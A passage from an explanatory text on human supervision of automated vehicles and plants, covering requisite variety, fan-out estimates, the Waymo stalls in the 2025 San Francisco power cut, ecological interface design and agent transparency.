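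Suppose the supervisor in the invented example has a button that saves 12 minutes but never presses it, because it moves so many stops that the other customers complain. The supervisor then uses the 8-minute response for delays of 12 to 15 minutes, which leaves the vehicle 4 to 7 minutes late. The number of outcomes doubles from four to eight. A designer would discover this by reading the log of what supervisors pressed, but not by counting the buttons on the console.

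Effective variety also shrinks as time passes. Once the 7 seconds for approving vehicle 3's request have passed, the supervisor's only safe response is to make the vehicle wait. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time and too little reach among the ways variety can be insufficient. The invented company would have too little reach if its only recovery van were on the far side of town when a vehicle blocked an ambulance entrance.

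Chin and colleagues apply their framework to individuals, organized groups and humanity as a whole. At the largest scale, it can suggest where control might fail, but it cannot provide a count like the one for late deliveries.

### Closing the gap

A designer who finds too few usable responses can reduce the disturbances or add responses. In the invented desk example, several remedies could cut the remaining outcomes from four to two, with different tradeoffs.

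The company could filter out some disturbances by keeping its vehicles off the roads that cause the longest delays. The vehicles might then lose at most 7 minutes. With eight possible delays, four well-chosen responses would leave at least two outcomes. However, routes would be longer, or the company would stop serving some customers. Filtering only the *alerts* is much easier and looks similar on the screen, but the vehicles are still late.

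The company could add responses. Eight settings, saving from 0 to 14 minutes in steps of two, would also leave two outcomes, as long as the display distinguished eight bands of delay. Choosing among more options takes more effort, which Wang and colleagues call a selection cost. They suggest organizing responses in a hierarchy, so that an agent normally works with a small relevant set and opens the full set only when it needs to. A supervisor's menu could be organized the same way.

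The company could also delegate some decisions to the vehicle. If the vehicle can save 2 minutes by taking a shorter street, and the supervisor keeps the original four responses, together they can save any even number of minutes from 0 to 14. Only two outcomes then remain. Delegating would also reduce the supervisor's practice, a drawback that Bainbridge described and the table omits.

Finally, the company could add people. A second supervisor doubles the time available but increases the variety only if they can distinguish or do something the first cannot. Adding people also increases the wage bill and the work of coordination, since the number of working relationships to maintain rises from one between two people to fifteen among six.

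Kyle Behymer and John Flach argued in 2016 for designing people and machines as one system. In their model, several people and automated agents each perceive and act on the same problem, and communicate with one another. Their central argument is that people and technology together could have more variety than either has alone, especially if they coordinate well. In a commentary in the same journal, Dubberly Design Office objects that the model leaves out goals and any account of what good communication consists of.

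The delegated round shows why communication between the supervisor and the vehicle matters so much. If the vehicle is 4 minutes behind, the supervisor can bring it back on time by saving 4 minutes. But if the vehicle also saves 2 minutes without the supervisor knowing, it arrives 2 minutes early and has to wait outside a locked shop. The two have eight combined responses in principle, but they benefit from them only if each knows what the other is doing.

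People also introduce errors. The NTSB found that a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven companies that run autonomous vehicles, reports that all seven claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff.

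How much variety to provide is a matter of judgement. Dubberly Design Office compare it to deciding whether to build for a hundred-year flood, which means weighing the likelihood of a disturbance against the cost of resisting it.

### Fan-out

Ashby's law in its simple form treats one disturbance at a time, but a supervisor of several machines also has to get round them all. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can operate. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the person needs to bring it back up. Fan-out is then:

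fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle at the hypothetical desk runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While one vehicle runs alone, the supervisor has time to help nine others for a minute each. The same calculation applies to someone running several coding agents at once.

The estimate assumes that help starts at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) add waiting time to interaction time, which lowers fan-out. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another, wait while the supervisor works out what to do, or wait because the supervisor has lost awareness and does not realize that it needs help.

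| Invented desk | Runs alone | Help and waiting | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help starts at once | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| Supervisor needs half a minute to regain awareness | 9 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 7 |
| Vehicles also ask for help every 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3 |

The supervisor at the desk has twelve vehicles, which is too many in all three cases. If each request takes 1.5 minutes of the supervisor's time, attending to all twelve takes 18 minutes. Each vehicle runs for only 9 of those minutes, so on average 6 are running. With seven vehicles, a round takes 10.5 minutes, each vehicle runs for 9 of them, and the average is again 6. The five extra vehicles only increase the number stopped in the street.

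Even seven vehicles may be too many, because a supervisor overseeing seven never has a free moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying below that limit would reduce the number of vehicles to four. Routine checking takes further time, and under Senders's model it could fill much of a shift on its own.

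Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation where each operator supervised four military drones and revised their prepared plan when targets or threats changed. Including the waiting times reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of waits caused by lost awareness. The reduction was still 36 per cent in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. These percentages compare one prediction with another. Every operator had four drones, so the experiment did not measure how many an operator could manage.

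Adding every kind of waiting to the interaction time is also rather pessimistic. If the supervisor is helping vehicle 2 and has not noticed that vehicle 5 needs help, vehicle 5's wait takes up none of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit rather than an accurate prediction.

Neglect time and interaction time are hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users step in early if they don't trust a robot, so its neglect time depends partly on the user. A designer could also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but it wouldn't get any more work done. As the number of robots grows, users need more effort to remember what each one is doing, which lengthens every interaction. Interaction time is also mostly thinking, which no one can observe directly.

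In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore used the equation in reverse. They measured how many robots people could keep active and how long each stayed active, then calculated the interaction effort. For example, if users keep five robots active and each runs for 10 minutes per instruction, each instruction must take about 2 minutes of attention. A researcher can also add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials but gives a realistic answer.

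*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that the older fan-out models are too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how its user behaves. It splits neglect time into two parts, one of which measures only the robot. A company planning a remote desk can therefore use fan-out to rule out staffing plans that cannot work, but it needs a trial with real supervisors to decide how many robots each one can oversee.

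### When every vehicle asks at once

All these averages assume that the vehicles need help at different times. Suppose a hundred of the invented desks pool their 1,200 vehicles, and each vehicle needs help 5 per cent of the time. On average, 60 vehicles need help at any moment. If their needs are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7.5. A staff of 83, three standard deviations above the average, would almost always be enough.

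If a power cut makes 30 per cent of the fleet request help at the same moment, the 83 supervisors receive 360 requests and at least 277 vehicles have to wait. If the desks run day and night, two hours of such events a year would raise the annual average of 60 by less than 0.1, so a manager who plans from that average would have no warning of them.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a March 2026 hearing, more than 1,500 of them stalled at dark junctions or in traffic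 lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the San Francisco power cut. However, a vehicle sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the same explanation from the company's statement. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power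 Outage*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman also attributed the trouble to too many vehicles asking for help at once.

The explanation is plausible and fits what people saw in the streets, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Waymo. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per vehicle. Two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had partly answered the second question, putting the number of assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the same figures from the company's reply to Senator Markey.

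That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. By the fan-out formula, each vehicle would have to run without help for 42 times as long as its request takes, or 21 minutes for a 30-second request. This may well be realistic on an ordinary day, especially since part of the fleet will be parked. Nobody outside the company can check, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in. But if 1,500 requests arrived at once, each of the 70 assistants would have more than 21 to handle. At one minute per request, the last vehicle would wait over 20 minutes, even if every assistant worldwide were working on San Francisco.

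In Ashby's terms, the power cut produced many requests but little variety. Most of the requests were presumably about whether to proceed through a dark junction. The assistants had a suitable response but could not give it often enough, which is the kind of shortage that Chin and colleagues describe as a lack of variety in time. A designer could solve this by letting an assistant answer many vehicles at once, if the junctions were similar enough for a single answer to be safe.

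Waymo chose mainly to delegate more decisions to the vehicles. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. After this one, it began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that vehicles could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had set up a system to prioritise urgent problems. Fewer requests should mean shorter queues in the next power cut. But if the new software misjudges a particular kind of junction, every vehicle that reaches one could make the same mistake without requesting confirmation.

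## Designing a display around the constraints of the work

Ecological interface design is a method of building displays for problems that nobody has encountered before and that no alert or procedure covers. The designer works out the purposes, physical laws and limits that govern the work and shows them on the screen, so that the supervisor can see when one of them no longer holds. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people run power stations and similar plants, introduced the method around 1990. They took the word "ecological" from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

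### One gauge for every sensor

Designers of traditional control rooms gave every sensor its own gauge. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) criticizes this approach by imagining someone tying a shoe with a display like this. The operator cannot see or touch the shoe, types commands to two robotic arms, and watches fifteen meters that show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe in three dimensions. Even if every reading is correct, the operator has to work out from fifteen numbers whether there is a knot. No meter shows the tension in the laces, which would help to reveal that one had snapped.

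Mulder, Borst and van Paassen write in *Designing for Situation Awareness* that 1960s cockpits had a dial for practically everything engineers could measure, and crews had to combine the readings in their heads. Engineers concluded that this was too hard for people and moved much of the cognitive work into software. Pilots now have a low workload most of the time, but if a basic sensor fails and the software fails with it, they suddenly have to make sense of the readings themselves.

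Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, divide events in a plant into three kinds. Operators handle familiar events from experience. For rare events that the designers foresaw, they have procedures and automatic controls. They have to improvise during events that nobody foresaw, which are the ones that most often threaten lives. Rasmussen's laboratory in Denmark reviewed 29 serious cases in nuclear plants and 100 accidents in air transport. The errors that caused them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that the designers had not anticipated or could not have.

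Designers often decide what to display by listing possible accidents and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one, but this leaves out any accident not on the list. Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from relations that hold whenever the plant is working properly. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave through the outlet or raise the level. A cracked wall, a loose joint or a drain valve left open would break this relation, as would any unforeseen fault that let water out. The operator can see that a relation has broken only if the display includes every quantity in it. Since nobody knows in advance which relation will break, the display has to cover them all.

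Vicente and Rasmussen also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem. It is too narrow to support their position, but the argument from broken relations doesn't depend on it.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three ways people control a system. In *skill-based* behaviour, they act smoothly and without deliberation. In *rule-based* behaviour, they respond to a familiar cue with a familiar action. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, they reason from their understanding of how the system works. An operator controlling a water tank might nudge a valve to hold the level at a mark (skill), start a second pump when the level drops below a red line (rule), or try to work out why the level is falling when more water is coming in than going out (knowledge).

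Only the third kind can deal with something new, but it is slow and can produce large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic gave more answers that were exactly right, but its answers varied more than ten times as much as judgments by eye, which were rarely exact but always close. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that a display should let operators rely on their eyes as far as the task allows, while still supporting them when they have to reason.

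Operators tend to rely on a display's appearance whether or not it is reliable. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers often treated an industrial process as if it were physically laid out like the diagram on their screen. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of possible faults with some branches missing, people tended to overlook the missing faults, even if they were technical experts. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram at all. These results support building better displays, but they also mean that an incomplete ecological display could do harm.

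A cue that usually works can mislead. The operators at Three Mile Island used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the cooling system held. This worked as long as the water elsewhere in the system stayed liquid. Once it boiled and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer indicated the total, but the operators kept using it. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap. They argue that the display should have shown the operators directly that the water had reached boiling conditions.

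Their method has three principles, one for each kind of behaviour:

- **Skills.** Operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a valve's marker with a mouse. The display should group its elements in the same way that practised operators group their movements.
- **Rules.** Each constraint of the work should have its own consistent visual cue, so that a cue does not change its meaning when something breaks.
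- **Knowledge.** The display should contain a model of the whole work, organized by purposes and the means of achieving them, so that operators can reason with it without having to hold it in memory.

### Modelling the work

The model in the third principle is the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical layout. Vicente and Rasmussen demonstrated it on DURESS, a simulated plant they used for research. The operator has to keep one of the plant's two reservoirs at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while supplying the water customers demand from each. The operator controls two pumps, six valves and two heaters. Changes take time to have an effect, and heating an empty reservoir will damage it.

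| Level | What it describes | One DURESS reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | Laws and balances | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalized function | Processes | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | Equipment and its settings | Pumps, valves, heater, tank |
| Physical form | Location and appearance | Where the pipes run |

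Moving down the table shows how something happens, and moving up shows why. The heater is there to supply heat, which maintains the energy balance, which keeps the water at 40 °C. The effects of a fault travel upwards. A leak in the tank first disturbs the storage of water, then the balances, and finally the supply to customers. An operator who notices a problem at the top can follow the links down to the equipment and ignore everything unconnected to the problem.

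The abstraction hierarchy describes the plant itself and would be the same if software ran it, whereas the goal-directed task analysis that Jones and Endsley use lists the decisions people have to make. Mulder and colleagues therefore regard the hierarchy as valid for both the human and the automated side. This makes it attractive for shared awareness, because both can refer to the same purposes and limits even if they store them in different forms.

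After building the hierarchy, the designer writes out the constraints. For a DURESS reservoir, the two most important are:

change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

temperature = stored heat / (volume × heat capacity of water)

The second equation shows that adding cold water to correct the volume also changes the temperature. Adding heat to correct the temperature does not change the volume, so it is best to settle the volume first. In an experiment with a similar simulated system, most people needed 12 attempts to discover this.

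The equations also supply the list of variables, here inflow, outflow, volume, stored heat and temperature. The designer has to check that sensors can measure each one or that software can calculate it from other readings. No instrument measures stored heat directly, so a programmer might use the second equation to calculate it from the volume and temperature. That equation would then always appear to hold, whatever was wrong with the plant. The *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness when its autopilot compared two positions that came from the same source. To make the equation a real check, the software has to keep a separate account of the heat that enters and leaves.

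The last step is to make the constraints visible. In the DURESS display, a bar across the top of one figure represents inflow, a bar across the bottom represents outflow, and a scale at the side shows volume. A line joins the ends of the bars, and its slope shows whether the volume should rise (top bar longer) or fall (bottom bar longer). The figure works like a funnel, so operators don't have to subtract one number from another. A second figure does the same for heat, and a sloping line between the two figures links volume, heat and temperature.

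Experiments can improve the content of such a display as well as its form, although Vicente and Rasmussen claim that they can improve only the form because analysis determines the content. In their own shoe example, the designer had not considered lace tension relevant, and watching people deal with a broken lace would be an obvious way to discover the omission.

### A balance that breaks

Suppose the meters on a reservoir like those in DURESS show 8 litres a minute coming in and 5 going out. The volume should rise by 3 litres a minute, but it rises by only 1. The operator can see from the display that 2 litres a minute are unaccounted for, even if no alarm has gone off and no procedure mentions this combination of readings.

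Different faults could produce the same broken balance. The tank may be leaking 2 litres a minute, the inflow meter may be reading 2 too high (so only 6 litres come in), or the outflow meter may be reading 2 too low (so 7 litres go out). All three fit the readings, because 8 − 5 − 2, 6 − 5 and 8 − 7 all equal 1.

The temperature can help to distinguish a leak from a reduced inflow. Suppose the water comes in at 10 °C and the heater supplies enough heat to warm 8 litres a minute to 40 °C. If only 6 litres are coming in, the heat meant for the other 2 litres warms the tank by 2 × 30 / 100 = 0.6 degrees a minute. A leak has no such effect, because the escaping water is at the same temperature as the rest. This assumes that the tank is well mixed and loses no heat through its walls. If the temperature holds steady, the operator can check for a leak by turning off the heater, shutting both valves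 for a minute and watching the volume.

| Cause | Temperature before the test | Volume with both valves shut |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of 2 litres a minute | Steady | Falls by 2 litres a minute |
| Inflow meter reads 2 too high | Rises by 0.6 °C a minute | Steady |
| Outflow meter reads 2 too low | Steady | Steady |

No two rows are the same, so the two observations together distinguish the three causes. But a volume gauge that registered only a third of every change would give the same results as the faulty outflow meter, and the operator would need a dipstick to tell them apart.

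Real readings also fluctuate, which Vicente and Rasmussen list among the limits of their method. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 litres a minute for each flow reading and 0.3 for the measured rise. In a healthy plant, the error in the balance would then have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.4 litres a minute. A gap of 2 is about five times that and hard to dismiss, but a leak of 0.4 would be lost among the ordinary fluctuations. Averaging 16 independent readings would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.1 and expose the small leak, but the operator would learn of it later, and averaging would not correct a meter that always reads too high.

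### Displays for moving vehicles

People who supervise vehicles spend less time diagnosing faults than plant operators do. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that the usual response to a mechanical failure in flight is to reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, watch the remaining resources, find somewhere to land and leave the repair to mechanics. The harder problem is coordinating actions over different time spans. Keeping an aircraft stable takes corrections every few seconds, following a path takes decisions over minutes, and planning the trip and its fuel covers hours. A display has to include the limits that matter for the time span the person is working on. For example, a pilot needs to know how the aircraft responds in the first seconds of a climb to avoid a mountain, but not to estimate an arrival time.

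The vehicles steer themselves, so the supervisor at the invented desk has no part in the fastest of these loops and mostly needs to see limits on the rest of the round. Vehicle 5's battery, for example, is too low to finish its round. A designer could draw its remaining charge as a column, beside a stack of blocks showing the charge needed for the deliveries and the drive home. The stack is 23 high and the column 18, so the supervisor can see the shortfall without arithmetic. If the supervisor drags one delivery to another vehicle, the stack shrinks to 18, which leaves no spare charge. Moving a second delivery leaves a margin of 5.

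The *solution space diagram* for air traffic control is a more elaborate example. Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Mulder and colleagues describe the usual way of automating this, in which software calculates how close two aircraft will come and recommends a manoeuvre. The controller cannot see why the software chose that manoeuvre or what would happen if they ignored the advice. The solution space diagram instead shows the controller the whole range of choices.

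The diagram is a ring around the aircraft that the controller has selected. Each point in the ring represents a velocity that the aircraft could fly. The point's direction from the centre is the heading, and its distance from the centre is the speed, between the aircraft's minimum and maximum. For each nearby aircraft, the software shades a triangle containing the velocities that would bring the selected aircraft within 5 miles of it. The controller chooses a velocity in an unshaded area and directs the aircraft to fly it.

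The geometry behind a triangle can be worked through with two aircraft at the same height. Aircraft A is flying north at 400 knots. Aircraft B is 30 miles north and 30 miles east of A and is flying west at 400 knots, so both will reach the same point in four and a half minutes. The software proceeds in three steps:

1. It subtracts B's velocity from A's to find how A moves relative to B. In this case A moves north-east, straight at B.
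2. It finds the directions of relative movement that would bring A within 5 miles of B. They form a cone that points at B. The aircraft are 42.4 miles apart, so the cone extends arcsin(5/42.4), or 6.8 degrees, to either side.
3. It adds B's velocity back to every velocity in the cone. This gives a triangle of velocities that A should avoid.

When both aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A changes the direction of its movement relative to B by half the angle of the turn. The cone extends 6.8 degrees to either side, so A has to turn by about 14 degrees to leave it. A right turn would take it behind B. Slowing to below about 315 knots would also work, if A can fly that slowly. The diagram shows the controller all these options at once as unshaded areas. It does not rank them, so the controller can choose the smallest change of course or the one that keeps the aircraft closest to its route.

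The diagram looks nothing like the DURESS funnel. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a blog post by a contributor to the method, explains that its title question has no answer because ecological interface design is a process for exploring the work and finding useful ways to represent it. Four displays in the post were designed through that process, and they share no common form.

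### Experiments with working sensors

Vicente and Rasmussen's first experiment compared two displays of DURESS. One showed only the equipment settings and the variables the operator has to keep on target. The other added the higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy, such as flows and balances. Novices and people with theoretical training watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time. The plant behaved normally, had a single fault, or changed at random in ways that broke the laws of physics. The participants then recalled the final values and diagnosed the plant's state. They had no training in diagnosing faults, no feedback and no warning of which faults to expect.

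The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among people with theoretical training. Participants who remembered the flows and balances more accurately also diagnosed more accurately, but memory for the equipment settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. These results support including the higher levels in the display. They are weaker evidence about the graphics, because the two displays differed in information as well as design. The participants also watched the plant without controlling it.

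Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente later had people control DURESS almost daily for six months, some with an ecological display and some with a conventional one. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition* (1996), they reported little difference in average time on routine tasks, but people with the conventional display were less consistent and sometimes took far longer than usual. An average over routine work would hide most of this advantage, and a method intended for unforeseen events should be judged partly on how people perform at their worst.

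In a 2000 experiment on sensor failures, Catherine Burns varied how closely a display placed related items in space and time. People detected faults fastest when the display had little of this integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it had the most, even though the most integrated display contained no more data than the others. Detection and diagnosis may therefore call for different designs, or for a simple alert combined with an integrated display.

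In 2001, Ham and Yoon compared three ecological displays of a nuclear plant's cooling system. The one that explicitly linked the plant's processes to its physical balances produced significantly better performance. Since all three displays were ecological, the result suggests that performance depends on how designers apply the method as well as whether they use it.

The most realistic test of the method in the nuclear industry took place in a full-scale control room simulator. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) had licensed operators use traditional displays, newer displays designed around users' tasks, and ecological displays. Some scenarios had written procedures and others did not. On two measures, the ecological displays improved situation awareness in the scenarios without procedures, mainly while the operators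 were detecting the problem. They did not improve it in the other conditions, and operators who used them sometimes scored lower on one of the measures.

This roughly matches the theory's prediction, since the method is meant for events without a ready solution. But the advantage appeared only in one combination of display, scenario and phase, and experiments that test many combinations are more likely to produce such a pattern by chance. Agreement between the two measures makes chance a less likely explanation. The result gives plant managers a reason to add ecological displays for emergencies without procedures, but not to replace the displays operators use when following procedures.

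### When the sensors are wrong

An ecological display presents data in a form people can take in at a glance, which could make wrong data more convincing. Critics have worried that operators would go on trusting the display after the sensors behind it had failed. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, reviewed the studies of this problem and concluded that the displays are not vulnerable by default. Their vulnerability depends on how completely and how well the designer has put the abstraction hierarchy on the screen.

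An ecological display may also be less useful for diagnosing failures when it has too few sensors. In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004), Reising and Sanderson tested an ecological display and a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with a minimal set of sensors and with a much fuller one. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set. Borst and colleagues take this as support for showing operators all the relevant information.

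The leaking reservoir shows how having too few sensors can hide a fault. If the company left out the outflow meter to save money, the software can calculate the outflow from the other readings. With 8 litres coming in and the volume rising by 1, it calculates an outflow of 7 litres. The funnel on the screen looks balanced, and the 2 litres running onto the floor appear as part of the supply to customers. The operator would be better off with a blank space where the outflow should be. A designer can at least make calculated values look different from measured ones, so that the operator knows which balances are real checks.

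In 2013, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente studied the related problem of noisy sensors in process control. Borst and colleagues count their results among the promising ones for ecological displays. Most of this research comes from plants that people controlled by hand. A supervisor who only approves or rejects a machine's advice has fewer chances than someone adjusting the valves to notice that the readings don't respond as they should.

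Borst and colleagues tested the solution space diagram with automated advice. Their simulation used radar data to place the aircraft symbols on the screen, but drew the diagram's triangles from positions the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in such broadcasts. Messages can arrive late or go missing, so the reported position usually lags behind the aircraft along its track.

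An error of this kind can make a collision course look safe. In the earlier example, suppose B's broadcast position lags by 7.5 miles, so that the software places B 37.5 miles east of A instead of 30. The cone now extends from about 45.4 to 57.3 degrees east of north. A's movement relative to B is still at exactly 45 degrees, so the diagram would show A's present velocity just outside the triangle, in the safe area, although the two aircraft are on course to collide. Software that relied on the same broadcasts would also recommend no change to A's velocity.

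The error is visible on the display because the triangle points about 6 degrees to the side of B's radar symbol. A controller who knows which triangle belongs to which aircraft can spot the mismatch. If the symbol and the triangle both came from the broadcasts, they would shift together and no mismatch would appear. Even with two sources, the mismatch is easy to miss when triangles overlap or the aircraft are far apart. Borst and colleagues calculate that an error of 7.5 miles is no longer noticeable by eye beyond about 50 miles.

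To make it easier to see which triangle belonged to which aircraft, the display highlighted an aircraft when a user clicked its triangle, and highlighted the triangle when the user moved the mouse over the aircraft. Sixteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology monitored software that occasionally recommended a manoeuvre. They had 30 seconds to check each recommendation, rate how far they agreed with it, and accept or reject it. If they did nothing, the software carried it out. All of them already knew the diagram, but none was a professional controller.

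Highlighting significantly improved the detection and diagnosis of faults in the complex traffic scenario. It also appeared to change how people worked with the software, as they tended to take control themselves whether or not there was a fault. The diagram shows many safe solutions, so a person may prefer a different one from the software's, even when the software's is fine.

This second effect would be a problem for someone supervising many vehicles. If the hypothetical supervisor replaced sound plans with personal preferences, each request would take longer and fewer vehicles would keep moving. Borst and colleagues suggest balancing the aim of giving people more insight against that of getting them to accept a single recommendation. A designer could offer the full diagram only when the data sources disagree or the supervisor asks for it, but the supervisor would then depend on software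 to detect the disagreement.

### Objections to the method

Ecological interface design takes a lot of work. Mulder and colleagues, who use it themselves, call it difficult and sometimes tedious, and admit that it easily fails. Their work on keeping aircraft apart took several years. In the full procedure in Vicente's textbook, the designer analyzes the work domain, the control tasks, the possible strategies, the organization and the workers' competencies before drawing anything. The effort is easiest to justify where an unforeseen event could be disastrous. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that for predictable work, such as following set procedures, a model of what operators do is probably more useful.

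Critics also complain that the displays are cluttered. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014) discusses several such concerns and misconceptions. Mulder and colleagues draw on it to reply that an ecological display was never supposed to be simple, because it reflects complex work and experts make it for other experts. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a novice to understand the solution space diagram at first sight, but it is less convincing as a defence of clutter, since experts also have limited time. Borst and colleagues added the highlighting to their diagram partly because overlapping triangles could obscure the connections that made it useful. For twelve vehicles, a designer could show one summary per vehicle, such as the charge column, and open the details on request.

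A third objection is that much work has no physical laws to display. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that a display can show any constraint the designer can describe, including organizational policies and legal rules. They mention a library search system built on similar ideas, which its users liked very much, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Air traffic control partly supports them. The 5-mile separation is a rule that people chose, but the diagram also relies on the geometry of motion, which no pilot can break.

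A broken constraint is weaker evidence of a fault when the constraint depends on people's behavior than when it is a physical law. Water missing from a tank must have gone somewhere or been measured wrongly, but a queue of cars can fail to move for many innocent reasons. When vehicle 7 waits behind parked cars that its software has classified as a queue, a display could use the fact that a queue at a traffic light normally moves within one cycle of the light. If the cycle takes 90 seconds and nothing has moved after three minutes, either the vehicle has misinterpreted the scene or something is wrong in the street, such as a broken-down van or a driver looking at a phone. The designer should therefore expect more false alarms and present the broken expectation as a reason to open the camera.

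Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek want to move beyond the label "ecological", which they expect to become redundant as engineers come to judge displays by whether they support productive thinking, the ability to work out a solution nobody has taught. This answers some of the objections because it frees designers from any particular style of diagram, but it also makes the general method hard to test. If ecological displays have no common form, and any display's failure can be blamed on an incomplete analysis, a single experiment is only weak evidence against the approach. Individual displays are easier to test. An engineer can simulate a leak, a stuck meter and a delayed position, and compare how many of them operators find with the new display and with the old one.

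## Getting the machine and the supervisor to report to each other

An ecological display shows the supervisor the state of the work, but not how the machine's software has interpreted it or what the software will do next. Researchers use *transparency* to mean how fully a machine shows its actions, the reasons for them, its predictions and its level of certainty. The machine also needs information about its supervisor, such as whether anyone is free to answer a request.

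### What a message can contain

The best-known scheme for transparency is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues published in 2014. It follows Endsley's three levels of awareness. At level 1 the machine shows its goal and current action, at level 2 it adds its reasoning, and at level 3 it adds the outcome it predicts. Several experiments add a statement of uncertainty as a further step.

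The invented vehicle 7 has stopped behind parked cars that its software has classified as a queue. It could send the supervisor a message at each level:

| Content | Message from vehicle 7 | What the supervisor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What it is doing (level 1) | "Stopped behind four cars. Next delivery: 14 Mill Lane." | Very little, since nothing looks wrong |
| Why (level 2) | "Cars ahead are queuing at a traffic light." | Open the camera and see that the cars are empty |
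| What it expects (level 3) | "Queue should move within 90 seconds." | Notice after 90 seconds that the prediction has failed |
| How uncertain it is | "Confidence in queue: 0.70. Cannot detect drivers inside cars." | Know what to look for on the camera |

Messages like these would not help with vehicle 9, because its software would calculate them all from the slipped position estimate. To expose the error, a message would have to include the source of the estimate, for example "Position from satellites only. Last street sign read 600 metres ago."

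In a 2013 scheme, Joseph Lyons wanted people to understand how a robot senses its surroundings and reaches its conclusions (Bhaskara, 2017, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*). If a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, its supervisor needs to know this to doubt the result when the ground sensors are unreliable.

### Whether more disclosure helps

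In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, one of the few experiments with professionals, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship's navigators 16 traffic situations in which an autonomous system was avoiding collisions and groundings. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed.

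Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased workload overall, but it did not reduce the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning when the display was more transparent. They took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution when time is short.

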